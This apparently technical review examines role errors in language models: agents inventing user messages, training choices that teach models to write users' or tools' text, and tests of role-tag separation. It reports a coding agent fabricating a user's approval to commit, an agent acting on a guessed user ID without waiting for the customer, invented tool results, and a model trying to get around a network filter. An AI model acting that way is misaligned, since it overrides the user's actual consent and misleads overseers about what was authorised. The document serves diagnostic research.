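| The model opens a user's turn | The model's output contains an end-of-turn token and the user's role tag, and then the message |
| The model writes the user's words in its own turn | The message stands under the assistant's tag, with at most an ordinary word such as "Human:" before it |
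| Training included users' text | The same as in one of the two rows above, so a decision would also need the loss mask used in training |

The second row is the least likely for a commercial service, because the software normally stops the model at its end-of-turn token. The third fits Young's messages and the one in the coding editor, where "Human:" appeared on the screen as plain text. It also fits the commit case, where the screen marked the invented approval with the same symbol as the model's other output and the user's real input with a different one, so the program apparently did not treat the approval as his. Dwyer's cases remain unresolved, and only Anthropic could settle them, because, as Ronacher points out in *Better Models* (2026), it has not published the format in which Claude receives a conversation.

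### How often it happens

None of these reports gives a rate, and nobody knows how many Claude Code sessions ran without an invented message. The cases that reach the public are the alarming ones, and Dwyer suspects that people notice the error only when the model gives itself permission to do something bad. If the model invents a user message like "thanks, that's enough", the session ends and the error may never be reported. The true rate could be far higher than the few posts suggest, or it could be tiny, but even a tiny rate per turn adds up when an agent takes hundreds of turns.

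In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8, another model scored about 2,600 simulated sessions for each model tested. One score, "situational hallucination", covers made-up contents of files, tool outputs or past user turns. An invented instruction credited to the user would presumably count, but the score doesn't separate it from an invented file, and no other score in the audit isolates this error. Some sessions ran through a Claude Code interface, but Anthropic was mainly testing the model and not its products, so the audit could easily miss a labelling fault in Claude Code.

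Real use gives a better chance of catching such errors, and Anthropic monitors most of the traffic from its own staff. It reports that Opus 4.8 tried to get around a network filter in less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. It does not list messages written in a user's name among the behaviours found by this monitoring. There may have been none, or the monitor may not have been set up to flag them, since its purpose is to find misconduct and a polite "yes, please commit" doesn't look like misconduct. For Opus 4.7, *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, summarises the failures that Anthropic recorded, which include misleading statements about earlier actions and occasional suggestions that the model is human. Those suggestions might be role errors or only lapses of persona, and it is impossible to tell which without the transcripts.

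Ronacher's investigation of a related format error shows how such errors could be measured properly. He works with Pi, a coding agent whose editing tool accepts a list of changes, each with an old and a new text. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added made-up fields to these entries, so Pi rejected the calls, even though the old and new texts were correct in those he inspected. Older Claude models did not do this. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered the error, but when Ronacher had Opus 4.8 continue one user's saved session, about 20 percent of the attempts failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the session halved the rate. A strict mode, which presumably prevents the model from generating fields that the tool doesn't define, eliminated the error in his runs.

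Anyone with a saved session in which a model invented a user's message could do the same. They could rerun the session many times from just before the error and count how often the error recurs, then remove the background notice or shorten the history and count again. Ronacher chose his session because it showed the fault, so the 20 percent rate doesn't measure how often Pi's users encounter the fault. But the result shows that an error can be frequent in one context and absent in another, which may be why some users of Claude Code see invented messages several times a day and others never do.

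All of these models had broad training, and none was fine-tuned on a single narrow task. The reports therefore show that role errors occur without narrow fine-tuning, but not whether narrow fine-tuning makes them more common. Ronacher's explanation is the most relevant to that question. He suspects that Anthropic trained its newer models inside Claude Code or something very like it. Claude Code's own editing tool takes one old text, one new text and an optional extra setting. The program also accepts alternative names for fields, drops unknown fields and retries when tool-call markup leaks into the visible text. A model trained there could learn to expect an extra field and would not be penalized for inventing one. If Ronacher is right, heavy training on one program's format can make a model worse at using another's, even when it is only part of a much broader training.

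## A measured case: preference training that made a model answer as a character

In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (October 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to flatter its users less. Afterwards, it sometimes answered as one of the people in the user's story. Unlike the reports about Claude Code, this study reports how often a narrowly trained model made role errors.

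### Training with simulated stakeholders

Social sycophancy is a form of flattery in which a model sides with users about their own conduct more often than other people would. Before the training described here, Qwen3-8B endorsed the user's action in 82.6 percent of its answers to advice questions that took an explicit stance, compared with about half for human answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this happens partly because training focuses on the user and ignores everyone else affected by the advice. Their method, Pluralistic Preference Optimization (PlurPO), uses a frozen copy of the model to supervise the copy being trained.

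1. The frozen copy reads the user's post, lists people with a stake in it and keeps the three most relevant. If a researcher asks whether AI can write their conference reviews, these are the papers' authors, the area chair and the researcher's partner.
2. The learning copy writes ten candidate answers. Some respond to the post directly, and others follow an instruction to respond from one stakeholder's perspective. Two use a technique from *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier study of social sycophancy, in which the model retells the post from another person's point of view and then answers the retelling. Without this variety, a model that usually sides with the user would produce few critical answers to learn from.
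3. The frozen copy classifies each candidate as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then simulates the three stakeholders and the user, each of whom accepts or vetoes the candidate.
4. The program pairs answers that all four accept with answers that at least one vetoes, and marks the accepted ones as preferred.

The learning copy trains on these pairs through a LoRA adapter, and the whole cycle runs three times. The loss adds a second term to DPO:

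$$L = -\log \sigma(s_c - s_r) - \frac{\alpha}{n} \log p(y_c \mid x)$$

The first term is the DPO loss, where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are again the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, with the constant in those scores set to 0.1. The second is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer $y_c$ to the post $x$, averaged over the answer's $n$ tokens and multiplied by the weight $\alpha$. This loss comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), which shows that on school maths problems, the preferred answers became less probable during plain DPO but more probable with the second term. The weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly the model learns to imitate the preferred answers, in addition to favouring them over the rejected ones.

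The method worked by its own measure. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the endorsement rate on advice questions fell to about 49 percent, almost exactly the human rate. On a set of statements about harmful conduct, it fell from 52.3 to 2.8 percent.

### Answers from inside the story

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues noticed that the trained model sometimes described, for example, its own hurt feelings. They call this role confusion. In a constructed example, a user writes that he told his sister he was ill to get out of babysitting and then went to a concert. An assistant that pushes back might say that his sister probably had to change her plans and deserves an apology. A model with role confusion might say, "I cancelled my shift because I believed you, and then I saw the photos." It makes much the same criticism, but it speaks as the sister and invents the shift and the photos.

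This is a borderline speaker error. The model still writes under the assistant's tag and addresses the user, but it answers as the sister, a persona nobody requested. The sister has no turn in the conversation, so the model hasn't taken over another participant's turn. Some of the counted cases may be clearer speaker errors, because the study's definition also covers answers in the voice of the post's author, who is the user. The published rates don't separate these cases from the borderline ones.

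To correct the problem, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added another round of preference training. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and the frozen copy sorted them by whether an assistant or a stakeholder was speaking. The answers in which an assistant was speaking became the preferred ones. The table shows the share of answers with role confusion on 1,000 held-out prompts of each kind, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

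| Prompts | After the main training | After the corrective round |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended advice questions | 3.4% (2.4 to 4.7) | 0.6% (0.3 to 1.3) |
| Statements of harmful conduct | 26.7% (24.1 to 29.5) | 4.9% (3.7 to 6.4) |

According to the study, the extra round resolves the issue, but that overstates the result for the statements, where about one answer in twenty still came from a character. The round removed most of the stakeholder's voice but had little effect on the model's judgement, and the model pushed back about as often as before. Endorsement rates before the round were 45.0 percent on the questions and 2.7 percent on the statements, both close to those of the finished model.

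### Imitation as a possible cause

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training objective causes role confusion, but they don't test this directly. Their best evidence comes from tuning $\alpha$ on a separate set of advice questions, where they tried to match the human endorsement rate of 52.7 percent with as little role confusion as possible.

| Weight α | Endorsement rate | Role confusion rate |
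|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 80.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.7 | 49.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 33.2% | 12.9% |

Role confusion rises at every step, but the training's effect on the model's stance generally rises too. Plain DPO barely reduced the flattery, so its low rate of role confusion may only mean that little had changed. Comparing 0.5 with 0.7 partly avoids this problem, because the two endorsement rates are close enough for their confidence intervals to overlap, yet role confusion is more than five times as common at 0.7. This suggests that imitation itself causes the confusion, although repeating the training could shift these numbers. At 0.5, the rate was 1.8 percent in the tuning run and 3.4 percent in the main run, which used different prompts.

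A plausible explanation, though only an inference, is that the model learned to answer as a character from candidates written from a stakeholder's perspective. Suppose the model is told to respond as the sister and writes, "I cancelled my shift because I believed you." If all the simulated judges accept this answer, it becomes a preferred one. The loss then pairs it with the original post, apparently without the instruction to take the sister's perspective. The imitation term makes every token of the answer more probable, including "I" and "my shift", because it cannot separate the criticism from the voice. Later cycles draw candidates from the updated model, so the voice could build up. The study's instructions for adapting PlurPO to other models mention that later cycles may "pile up more contamination from stakeholder-voiced candidates", though as a cause of excessive criticism rather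 than of answering as a character.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports the reverse effect. It trained ten models, including Qwen3-8B, to give short first-person replies in a human voice to questions such as "What went through your mind?", and the models also learned the beliefs behind the replies. PlurPO was meant to train a judgement and may have changed the model's voice as well.

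Preference training can pass on an unintended trait by means other than imitation. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In one open model, OLMo-3-7B, DPO raised this rate from 12 to 32 percent, although the training data contained no clear instance of the behaviour. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half of that increase. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the part of the data with the strongest effect, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

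In that case the effect came mostly from the contrast between the answers, which seems to conflict with the $\alpha$ sweep. The difference may be that the sycophancy was spread thinly over the whole dataset, while a sister's voice is obvious in a single answer and easy to imitate. The contrast would teach the voice only if the preferred answers used it more often than the rejected ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are releasing their preference dataset, so other researchers can count how often each group uses the voice. They could also retrain the model without the answers that use it. The same dataset reduced flattery in the larger Qwen3-32B, but the study gives no role confusion rate for that model. If the voice comes from the data, the larger model should have picked it up too.

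### Why the statements fared worse

The two sets of prompts come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The advice questions are whole requests, mostly from Reddit. For the statements, Cheng and colleagues split posts from an advice forum into sentences and kept those that describe a potentially harmful action by the writer. PlurPO's study calls them statements of intent to cause harm, but many are confessions, such as "She begged me to tell her who it was, and so I did."

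Unlike an advice question, a bare confession doesn't give the assistant a task, and in ordinary writing the next line might well come from the person who has just been betrayed. A model that has learned to answer as stakeholders would then have fewer cues to answer as the assistant. This explanation fits the rates but is untested.

The training may matter as much as the prompts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, so the 3.4 and 26.7 percent come from different models. Training on the statements raised the share of answers with an explicit stance from 15.7 to 85.5 percent, while training on the advice questions raised it from 11.5 to 28.2 percent. Nearly all the explicit stances on the statements were critical, so the preferred answers there were probably critical too. Many of the critical candidates would have come from the stakeholder prompts. On the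 advice questions, the simulated judges vetoed critical and endorsing answers about equally often in the first cycle (84 and 85 percent). Running each model on the other's prompts would show how much of the gap comes from the training.

The choice of $\alpha$ was also based only on advice questions, where the chosen value looked safe because the rate of role confusion was 1.8 percent. The same value was then used for training on the statements, where role confusion was about fifteen times as common.

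### What the other tests missed

To check for side effects, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Qwen3-8B scored 82.3 percent before training, 82.3 after training on the statements and 82.1 after training on the advice questions. These scores show no sign of role confusion, which is unsurprising because a test of word limits doesn't include a wronged person for the model to speak for. The scores also presumably come from the finished models, after the corrective round. Another model, Phi-4, lost a few points on IFEval after the same kind of training, but the study doesn't report how often Phi-4 confused roles, so it's unclear whether the drop is related to role confusion.

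The endorsement rate did not reveal the error either. An answer in which the sister scolds the user still counts as pushing back, so the rate on the statements was only 2.7 percent even though the model spoke as a character in more than a quarter of its answers.

A filter may have hidden further errors. Before scoring an answer, a model judge checked whether it engaged with the user's situation, and the program sampled a new answer if it did not. Among other things, the filter rejects answers that turn into a role-play scene or continue the user's message. Continuing the user's message is a speaker error in the strict sense. If the filter also ran before the role confusion count, as the study's description suggests, the published rates leave out some of the clearest cases.

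### The model that counted the errors

GPT-5-mini counted these answers by judging whether the speaker claims to have personally experienced the events. It was instructed to ignore tone and pronouns and, in doubtful cases, to consider whether someone who knew only what the user had said could have written the answer. Ignoring tone and pronouns is sensible because harsh criticism and the word "I" are both normal in an assistant's reply. The test could still miss an answer like "I forgive you, but please don't lie to me again", which the sister could write from the user's account alone. It could also wrongly count an apology that the assistant drafts in the first person for the user to send.

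The study reports no comparison of this judge with human readers. Cheng and colleagues did compare the judge that measures endorsement with two human annotators, who labelled 800 answers. Its agreement with them on whether an answer endorsed or pushed back was substantial (kappas of 0.70 and 0.86).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that shows how much such mistakes could matter. If $p$ is the measured rate, $q_1$ the share of real cases that the judge catches and $q_0$ the share of clean answers that it passes, the estimated true rate is

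$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of clean answers. The measured rate of 26.7 percent would then correspond to a true rate of about 33 percent, and the measured 0.6 percent to about 0.1 percent. False alarms could therefore account for most of the lowest rates, but they can't easily explain the high rate on the statements.

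The size of the improvement is less certain, because a judge's error rates can differ between the models it compares (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). The corrective round trained the model away from answers that the frozen copy identified as a stakeholder's, so the remaining cases may be subtler, and GPT-5-mini may miss more of them. Having people label a few hundred answers from before and after the round would settle this.

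There is also no rate for the untrained model, so some of the remaining 4.9 percent could have been there before this training. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) reports that when users shared an experience and invited a reply in kind, a reasoning model invented a personal past on about 40 percent of its turns, and on 22 percent even under a plain assistant prompt. This differs from speaking as the user's sister, but it shows that a model can claim human experiences without any training on stakeholders' voices.

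### Rates from other training studies

Few training studies report a comparable figure, and the closest predates today's chat assistants. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a dialogue model on conversations from a fantasy game in which each speaker plays a character. The model sometimes took on its partner's identity. For example, while playing a guest, it told a thief, "I am your thief!" People chatting with the model flagged this error in 6.45 percent of its utterances, compared with 1.34 percent for human players. The errors were spread out, so they affected 35 percent of conversations. PlurPO's rates cover single answers, so users might see the error more often in longer conversations with PlurPO's model than those rates suggest.

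Shuster and colleagues also built an automatic classifier, but it labeled only about 93 percent of the human players' lines as in character. With that many false alarms, it could not have measured a 6 percent error rate by itself, so the human counts matter.

Naous and colleagues measured the reverse error, in which a model that should play the user reverts to acting as the assistant. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, the assistant said it didn't know, and a simple rule checked whether the simulated user then answered the question itself. Ordinary assistant models playing the user did so in roughly 20 to 60 percent of conversations, compared with 2 to 9 percent for models trained on users' turns.

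Further training was less reliable in the fantasy game. Shuster and colleagues tried penalising words that sounded like the wrong character, and mistaken identity rose from 6.45 to as much as 10.51 percent of utterances. Teaching the model to identify the speaker as a second task raised the rate to 10 percent, even though the model became good at that task. The rate fell furthest, to 2.23 percent, when they changed the network to process its character description again while generating a reply and used a classifier to choose among candidate replies.

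## Training choices that make a model write other participants' text

PlurPO's model probably learned the sister's voice from answers labeled with the assistant's own tag. Mistakes in preparing training data can teach a model to write other participants' text more directly. Leaving the end-of-turn token out of training can make the model continue past its own turn and write the user's next message. Training on tool output can teach it to invent tool results. Training on only one agent format can make the model use that format in ordinary chat. The training loss can look normal in all three cases, so developers need other checks.

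### Answers without a trained ending

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on support answers but sets the loss mask to 0 on the end-of-turn token. The new examples then work against the habit of stopping that the model learned in its main training. The loss includes the words that follow each full stop inside an answer but excludes the end-of-turn token after the last one, so the model gets thousands of counted examples of carrying on after a sentence and none of stopping.

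A model that keeps writing after a complete answer may add another paragraph, or it may write the user's next message, because that is what usually follows a complete answer in a conversation. The retailer's model might tell a customer that her parcel will arrive on Thursday and then write a thank-you message as if it were the customer.

Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, measured the effect of a similar mistake outside chat. They gave a model further training on raw text, and nearly all its benchmark scores improved. The exception was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the score fell from roughly 47 points to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, so the lower score did not reflect worse reasoning. Li and colleagues found that their training software had masked the loss on the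 token that marks the end of a text. When they restored that loss and left the data unchanged, the score rose to 66.44.

The two runs differed in only one way, so they are good evidence that a model can lose the ability to stop when its end token doesn't count in training. They used raw text, which has no user turns, so they don't show a role error or how often a chat model would write the user's message after the same mistake.

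Developers can also train a model to end its responses with the wrong token. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), a study of how one model can learn from another that splits text into different tokens, lists the ending tokens that several models use. Qwen models end a response with the token that closes a turn in ChatML. So does Kimi-K2.7-Code, although its vocabulary also contains a separate end-of-sequence token that a developer could easily pick by mistake. GLM-Z1 ends with an end-of-text token, but its settings also stop generation when it writes the tag that opens a user's turn or a tool's result. If the model starts to write one of those turns, this rule stops it at the tag, which hides the error from the user and may hide it from the developer too. The rule doesn't help if the model writes "Human:" as ordinary text, as in some of the reports about Claude.

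Even a low failure rate matters in long conversations. If a model fails to end its turn 2 percent of the time, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 turns is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

A developer who tries 20 single prompts has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failure. To reduce the risk over 50 turns to 1 percent, the failure rate would have to be about 0.02 percent per turn. Real failures are probably not independent, since Ronacher found that a related format error was frequent in one saved session and absent from fresh requests. If failures cluster like that at the same average rate, fewer than 64 percent of conversations will contain one, but some will contain several.

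To find the fault before training, a developer can print one example with the mask value beside each token and check the end of every assistant turn. After training, the developer can run a few hundred prompts, stopping generation only at the end-of-turn token or the length limit, and count the outputs that reach the limit or contain another participant's tag or message. Running the same test on the original model shows how many of these are new.

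### Tool and user text that counts as a target

An agent transcript usually contains more text from tools than from the model. For example, a transcript might have 40 system tokens, 20 user tokens, 30 tokens in a tool call, 200 in the tool's result and 50 in the answer. The table shows each part's share of the training under three different masks.

| Part | Tokens | Share with no mask | Share if only system and user text is masked | Share with the correct mask |
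|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message | 40 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| User message | 20 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool call | 30 | 9% | 11% | 37.5% |
| Tool result | 200 | 59% | 71% | 0% |
| Answer | 50 | 15% | 18% | 62.5% |

Without a loss mask, the tool result makes up 59 percent of the trained tokens, and everything the assistant wrote makes up less than a quarter. A mask written for two-party chat could raise the tool result's share to 71 percent if it excludes system and user messages but misses a separate tool role.

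These shares count tokens and don't measure how much the model learns from them, because a token that the model already predicts well adds little to the loss. Tool results often contain tokens that no model could predict, such as today's temperature in Tokyo. Since the model can't learn the right value, at best it learns which values are typical, and so learns to write plausible weather reports.

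Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a model trained on tool outputs learns to "hallucinate the environment". A web agent, for example, might make up the contents of a page or a confirmation screen instead of calling the tool and reading the result. Verma also warns that leaving user and system text unmasked during training leads a model to imitate the prompt instead of acting on it. Both warnings are a practitioner's advice, and Verma reports no experiment to support them.

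Other developers mask tool results for similar reasons. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions by querying a database. They argue that without the mask the model would learn to predict the rows the database returns and so memorise the contents of particular databases. *FaithEyes* (2026), a project on answering questions about images using code, describes the same mask as essential for a stable start to training. Both papers give these as reasons for a design choice, not as results from comparing training with and without the mask.

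*FaithEyes* also masks some of the assistant's own text. Some of its training examples contain a deliberately wrong tool call followed by a correct one, and the loss covers only the last response so that the model doesn't learn to make the mistake first. A mask based only on who wrote each token would include the wrong call in the loss.

*AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the effect of masking. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to solve competition maths problems by writing code. They improved their 20,000 training examples in steps and tested the model after each one. The last step, masking the code interpreter's output, coincided with a rise from 58.6 to 60.5 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and from 50.8 to 53.3 percent on the 2025 one. These are small gains on short exams, and the paper's description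 of the last step attributes them partly to examples in which the model corrects failed code, although its table lists adding those examples as a separate step.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the model invents results. When the AgentMath model finishes a block of code, the program pauses the model, runs the code and inserts the real output, so even a model that had learned to invent outputs would rarely do so.

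An earlier step in the same series is more relevant because it corrected interpreter outputs that the larger model had made up when writing the training solutions. Luo and colleagues replaced these with the results of actually running the code, and dropped or rewrote examples that no longer made sense. Accuracy rose from 52.8 to 56.3 percent on the 2024 exam and from 44.8 to 48.3 percent on the 2025 exam. Using a mask to exclude the invented outputs from the training targets would not have solved this problem alone, because they would remain in the input and still show the model that a tool's output need not match its code.

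Whether a model with this fault shows an invented result depends partly on where it stops. In ChatML, an unmasked example trains the model to write the tool call, the end-of-turn token, the user's tag and then the result. If the software stops the model at the end-of-turn token, the invented result doesn't appear. If the model omits the token, it does, so a missing end-of-turn token and an unmasked result are worse together than either is alone. An invented result can also appear when the layout puts the call and the result in the same turn, as AgentMath's does, and the software fails to pause the model between them.

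Verma recommends building the mask piece by piece while assembling each transcript, when the source of every piece is still known. A short program can then check that the mask is as long as the text, that at least some tokens count toward the loss, and that every tool result has a mask of 0. Reading one example alongside its mask takes half a minute and can save days of work.

Such checks matter because a setting may not do what its name suggests. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has an option to train only on the assistant's text. The option finds that text using markers in the chat template, and Verma reports that the template for Qwen3.5 lacks them. Depending on the version, the option then either raises an error or produces a mask of zeros, so the model learns nothing. A developer who responds by switching the option off will train the model on every participant's text.

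A developer can test the trained model with a tool whose output is unpredictable, such as one that returns a random code word. The developer gives the model a conversation that ends with a call to this tool, removes the usual stopping rules and lets the model continue. If the trained model makes up a code word much more often than the original model does, training has probably taught it to write the tool's responses.

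### One agent format in every example

If every training example contains a tool call, a model can fit the data by always making one, because no example shows when a call would be wrong. Capture errors seem most likely in this situation.

Using one format for all agent data is still a reasonable choice. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of multi-stage agent training, converts all its data to Qwen3's tool-call format. It argues that using several notations for the same operation makes a model learn each task less well and makes the calls harder to parse with a program. The risk comes from leaving out conversations that should contain no tool calls, and a developer can include those without changing the format of the rest.

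Adding examples without calls can also make a model worse at using tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models partly on widely used public datasets that contain many stock refusals. Accuracy on one part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, fell from 88.0 to 31.4 percent because the model had learned not to call tools, though it looked perfect on the researchers' own tasks. Filtering out the refusals brought accuracy back to 84.8 percent, but the model then learned not to decline when it should.

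Kovalenko and Redchych found that each kind of training example taught the model to respond only to its own cue. Training the model to decline when a needed tool was missing did not teach it to decline off-topic requests. Examples in which the available tool could almost fulfil the request restored its ability to recognise when no tool fitted, but the model then became worse at asking for confirmation. If formats work the same way, a few sample chats in the training data may protect only similar conversations.

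Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to call the old version of a tool after the tool has changed. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) changed each of three tools and measured how much models kept calling the old version. Before fine-tuning, scores ranged from 1.6 to 7.9 across the three tools. After 200 steps of SFT, they ranged from 16.1 to 37.9. By 800 steps, the score for one tool had fallen back to 7.6, but the other two were still above 20. These calls went to a recipient that the model's input no longer offered, so they are a kind of addressee error.

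In 2024, Agent-FLAN, an early project on training agents, already added examples to discourage models from inventing actions. But these tests all offer the model some tool, and no published study appears to report how often agent markup turns up in ordinary chat after narrow fine-tuning. The claim that it turns up there is based on the mechanism, users' experience and related results like those above.

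Reasoning could leak into answers in a similar way. OpenAI's gpt-oss models keep reasoning and answers in separate channels. If a developer fine-tunes such a model on examples that put both in one channel, the fine-tuning does not train the model to switch between channels, and the model may put its reasoning in the answer. This is a prediction based on the format, and how often it happens would have to be measured.

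Stray markup and labels are easy to count. A developer can send the model several hundred everyday questions with no tools available, before and after fine-tuning, and search the raw output for tool-call tags, labels such as "Thought" and "Action", and reasoning markers. The search needs the raw output because a chat program may remove the markup before displaying the answer. If 300 answers contain none, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, since a model with a 1 percent rate would produce 300 clean answers only about 5 percent of the time.

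### Asking a customer and not waiting for the answer

Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, show how training in one setting can disturb a model's dealings with users in another. In on-policy distillation, a student model attempts tasks and a teacher model assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. The feedback on token $y_t$ after the text $H_t$ is

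$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid H_t) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid H_t)$$

Training makes a token more likely if the feedback on it is positive and less likely if the feedback is negative. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the feedback is about −1.6. The loss never covers tool results or users' messages.

The student was a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Kong and colleagues trained copies of it on different kinds of task, including ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At each step in ALFWorld, the model thinks and then uses a tool to perform one action, such as going to a cabinet. The tool returns everything the model needs to know, so the model never has to ask anyone.

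They then tested the model on τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. In each turn, the assistant must either write to the customer or call a tool. If it does both, the program runs the call and doesn't deliver the message.

Training on ALFWorld raised the model's success there from 12.9 to 85.5 percent but lowered its success in customer service from 41.5 to 6.6 percent. To see why, Kong and colleagues searched for turns that contained a request, such as asking the customer to provide something, and counted how many also contained a tool call. The original model included a tool call in 1 of 2,278 such turns. After training on ALFWorld, the model included one in 5,022 of 5,328, or 94.3 percent. In one of these turns, it asked for the customer's user ID and immediately looked up an ID that appeared as an example in the tool's description.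 The tool returned an error because no such user existed.

Some calls that accompany a question don't depend on the answer, so a second language model reviewed the conversations. It judged that 4,411 of the 5,022 calls needed information or permission that the first model had only just requested. These calls occurred in 55.8 percent of conversations and in 98 of the 100 tasks. A human reviewer agreed with the second model on 118 of 120 sampled cases.

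This behavior fits an addressee error better than a speaker error. The trained model puts a question meant for the customer in a turn that reaches only the tool, then uses a guessed ID in place of the customer's reply. It is not a speaker error because the model writes as the assistant in these turns and adds no message under the user's tag. The behavior also resembles capture, since the turn begins with a sensible question but ends with a tool call, as every step in ALFWorld did. The search for request-like wording can't show whether capture is the cause.

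When the teacher handled the customer service tasks itself, it combined a request to the user with a tool call in only 14 of 2,081 turns, so the habit did not simply come from the teacher. The loss was computed only on the assistant's tokens, so the loss mask didn't cause the habit either. A model can therefore learn to bypass the user without being trained to predict a user's or a tool's words.

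The habit did not spread to every setting. When the ALFWorld model solved maths problems with a Python interpreter available, it tried to use the interpreter in 11.5 percent of attempts, down from 70.4 percent before training. Without tools, its maths accuracy was 41.7 percent, almost the same as the 42.4 percent before training. That score would have been far lower if the model had turned every answer into a tool call, but a small amount of stray markup could have gone unnoticed because accuracy is the only result for that setting.

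Adding customer service tasks and a teacher trained on them almost eliminated the problem. The share of requests that came with a call fell to 0.24 percent, and success in customer service rose to 68.9 percent, with little loss on ALFWorld. Adding maths tasks with a Python interpreter instead left the share at 25.6 percent. The maths tasks made the training more varied but, like ALFWorld, they had no customer whose reply the model had to wait for.

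### Masking parts of a tool call

Kong and colleagues also tried to prevent the habit without any customer service data, by changing which of the assistant's tokens received feedback. The table shows customer service results after 20 updates on ALFWorld.

| Tokens that received feedback | Tasks solved | Requests that came with a call |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 41.5% | 0.04% |
| All the assistant's tokens | 11.5% | 97.1% |
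| All except the markers around tool calls | 4.9% | 99.4% |
| All except whole tool calls | 3.0% | 99.7% |
| Only tokens with positive feedback | 3.6% | 83.5% |
| The 95% picked by comparing two versions of the teacher | 29.9% | 24.3% |

Masking only the opening and closing markers produced 4,424 invalid calls out of 15,441 complete ones, meaning that the text between the markers did not follow the required notation. When the mask covered whole calls, only 33 of 11,905 were invalid. This is probably because the original model could already write calls. Masking whole calls gave no training signal for writing them, while masking only the markers trained the model on the contents of a call without its boundaries. Training on an answer without its end-of-turn token has the same defect.

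The two runs may have differed in more than the intended tokens, because the program that located whole calls could extend the mask into later turns if a call lacked its closing marker. The number of invalid calls is also a weak measure of role confusion, since an invalid call is a format error that still comes from the assistant and still goes to a tool. A more relevant measure is how often the model asked the user a question and called a tool together, which it did in over 99 percent of cases with either mask. A well-formed call therefore doesn't show that the model waited for the user.

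Training on positive feedback alone produced a different failure, in which the model called tools that did not exist. Of its 8,573 correctly formatted calls, 7,531 named a nonexistent tool, and such calls appeared in 726 of 800 conversations. These are addressee errors in a loose sense, because there is no tool to receive the call. The invented names included "call_tool" and "action". In ALFWorld, "action" is the name of the field that holds the model's next step, so the model may have carried it over from the training format into another setting. Without negative feedback, training did not penalize such names. However, this run also kept only about 12 percent of the total feedback by weight, so its feedback differed in strength as well as direction.

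None of these runs shows what happens when developers leave tool results or user messages unmasked, because that text received no feedback in any of them.

The most successful selection method compared the teacher's token probabilities before and after its own training on ALFWorld, and left out the 5 percent of tokens whose probability had fallen most. About 98 percent of the omitted tokens were ordinary text outside tool calls, which may explain why masking the calls did so little. The marker that opens a call was nearly four times as likely to be left out as the average token. Both findings suggest the habit lies mostly in how the model plans its next step and decides to start a call.

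Weaker training probably does not fully explain the improvement. Kong and colleagues also tried leaving out the 2 percent of tokens with the most negative feedback. On the same texts, this rule removed about as much feedback by weight as the other rule, but the model still combined requests with calls 99.2 percent of the time. Even the best selection left that rate at 24.3 percent, far above the original model's 0.04, and all the students were small models from one family.

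## Experiments on the cues models use to tell roles apart

In ordinary training data, a role tag comes with other signs of who is speaking. The system text comes first and sets a task, the user text supplies the material, and the assistant text responds to it. A model could learn to tell roles apart by the tag or by one of these other signs, and its answers to ordinary prompts would look the same. Experimenters can find out which it uses by making the tag and the other signs conflict, for example by putting an instruction where data normally appears.

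### Training without attacks

Developers often fine-tune models to follow the system message even when the user's text contradicts it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, asked whether such models read the tags or only recognise phrases typical of attacks. They first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the usual kind of data, in which every attack comes from the user. They then gave it system messages with a rule about when to refuse, such as one for a financial assistant that must not recommend specific investments. They also added a sentence telling the model to ignore the rule, placing it in either the user's message or the system message.

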